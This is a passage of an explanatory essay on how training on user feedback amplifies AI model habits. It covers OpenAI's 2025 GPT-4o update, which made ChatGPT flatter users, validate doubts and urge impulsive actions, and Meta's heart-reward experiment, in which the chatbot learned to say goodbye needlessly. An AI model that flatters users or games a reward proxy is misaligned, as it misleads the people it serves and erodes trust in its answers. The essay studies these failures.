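Users may also see a harmful habit and like it. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose an agreeable answer loses 0.2 points under the main reward and gains 0.3 under the ratings. If the main reward has 70% of the weight, agreeing lowers the combined score by 0.05 points. If the two have equal weight, agreeing raises it by 0.05. The model then learns to agree, even though each reward scores the answer as before.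 OpenAI hasn't published the real weights.

OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy. The results of its other automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive signals from users and launched the update.

By Sunday, two days after the release was complete, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous model on Monday. Real use exposed the problem quickly, as Cursor's argument predicts, but OpenAI had already run a live trial with real users, and their approval had counted in the update's favour. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

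People can approve of an assistant's advice even when it does harm. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews three experiments by Cheng and colleagues with 2,405 participants. Advice that validated people's behaviour made them more certain they were right and less willing to repair a conflict, yet they rated the validating assistants higher. If a company used ratings like these to choose which traces to keep, it would favour traces that validate users.

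OpenAI's explanation for the sycophancy in its GPT-4o update is plausible but hasn't been tested publicly. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment and doesn't report testing a version without the ratings reward. It attributes the problem to reward training. OpenAI also fine-tunes its models on ideal responses written by people or existing models, but it doesn't link the sycophancy to that stage.

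### Hearts and farewells at Meta

Meta's experiment with heart reactions, mentioned earlier, does include a comparison. Han and colleagues trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on the reward model that predicts hearts. They then showed each version to real users, with at least a million prompts per version:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Messages containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
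|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 0.72% | 1.53 |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 |

Both versions trained for hearts also ended their replies with about half as many follow-up questions. In one conversation, the version with the highest weight kept saying goodbye while the user typed gibberish.

This change probably began with a correlation between farewells and hearts. Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart, and people often give one at the end of a pleasant conversation, when a chatbot has reason to say goodbye. Farewells are therefore more common among messages with hearts, even if the word "bye" doesn't make people more likely to give one. The reward model received up to ten earlier turns as input, but it evidently didn't distinguish the effect of the word from the effect of its timing well enough to prevent unnecessary farewells. Han and colleagues suggest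 rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness.

A growing habit can be easy to miss. Han and colleagues saw no reward hacking when they read the middle version's responses, even though its rate of "bye" had nearly tripled. They noticed the increase only when they counted the word.

Here, too, the model didn't imitate its deployed traces; Meta used them to train the reward model. The chatbot then wrote four new answers to each prompt, and Meta trained it on the one with the highest score. The baseline had the same training without the heart reward, so the comparison is good evidence that this reward increased farewells. It doesn't show whether the habit would keep growing if Meta collected reactions to the changed chatbot and trained again.

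### Habits that never become incidents

These cases show that the conditions for amplification occur in real products. We can't infer from them how often this happens, because companies usually investigate habits that someone has noticed. Mentions of goblins are funny and easy to count, and the sycophancy was obvious within days. A habit that stays at 10% from one model to the next produces no sudden change for anyone to notice, even if every generation trains on examples of it.

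Outside measurements don't fill this gap yet. Wu and colleagues reviewed evidence on models from eight developers up to 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements for the newest models. Even repeated tests of one product can mislead, because a company may replace the model without changing its name. Xiaomi did this with MiMo-V2.6-Pro in September 2026 to reduce repeated tool calls. Outside testers tracking that habit would have needed the exact time of each test to know which model they had measured.

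Incident reports also rarely show what would have happened without the suspected cause. Meta's report includes a baseline for the heart reward, but OpenAI and Cursor published no equivalent for the habits they describe. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements might show how much of the increase in goblins in GPT-5.5 came from the old reward and how much from the recycled examples, but only someone with access to the training runs could make them.
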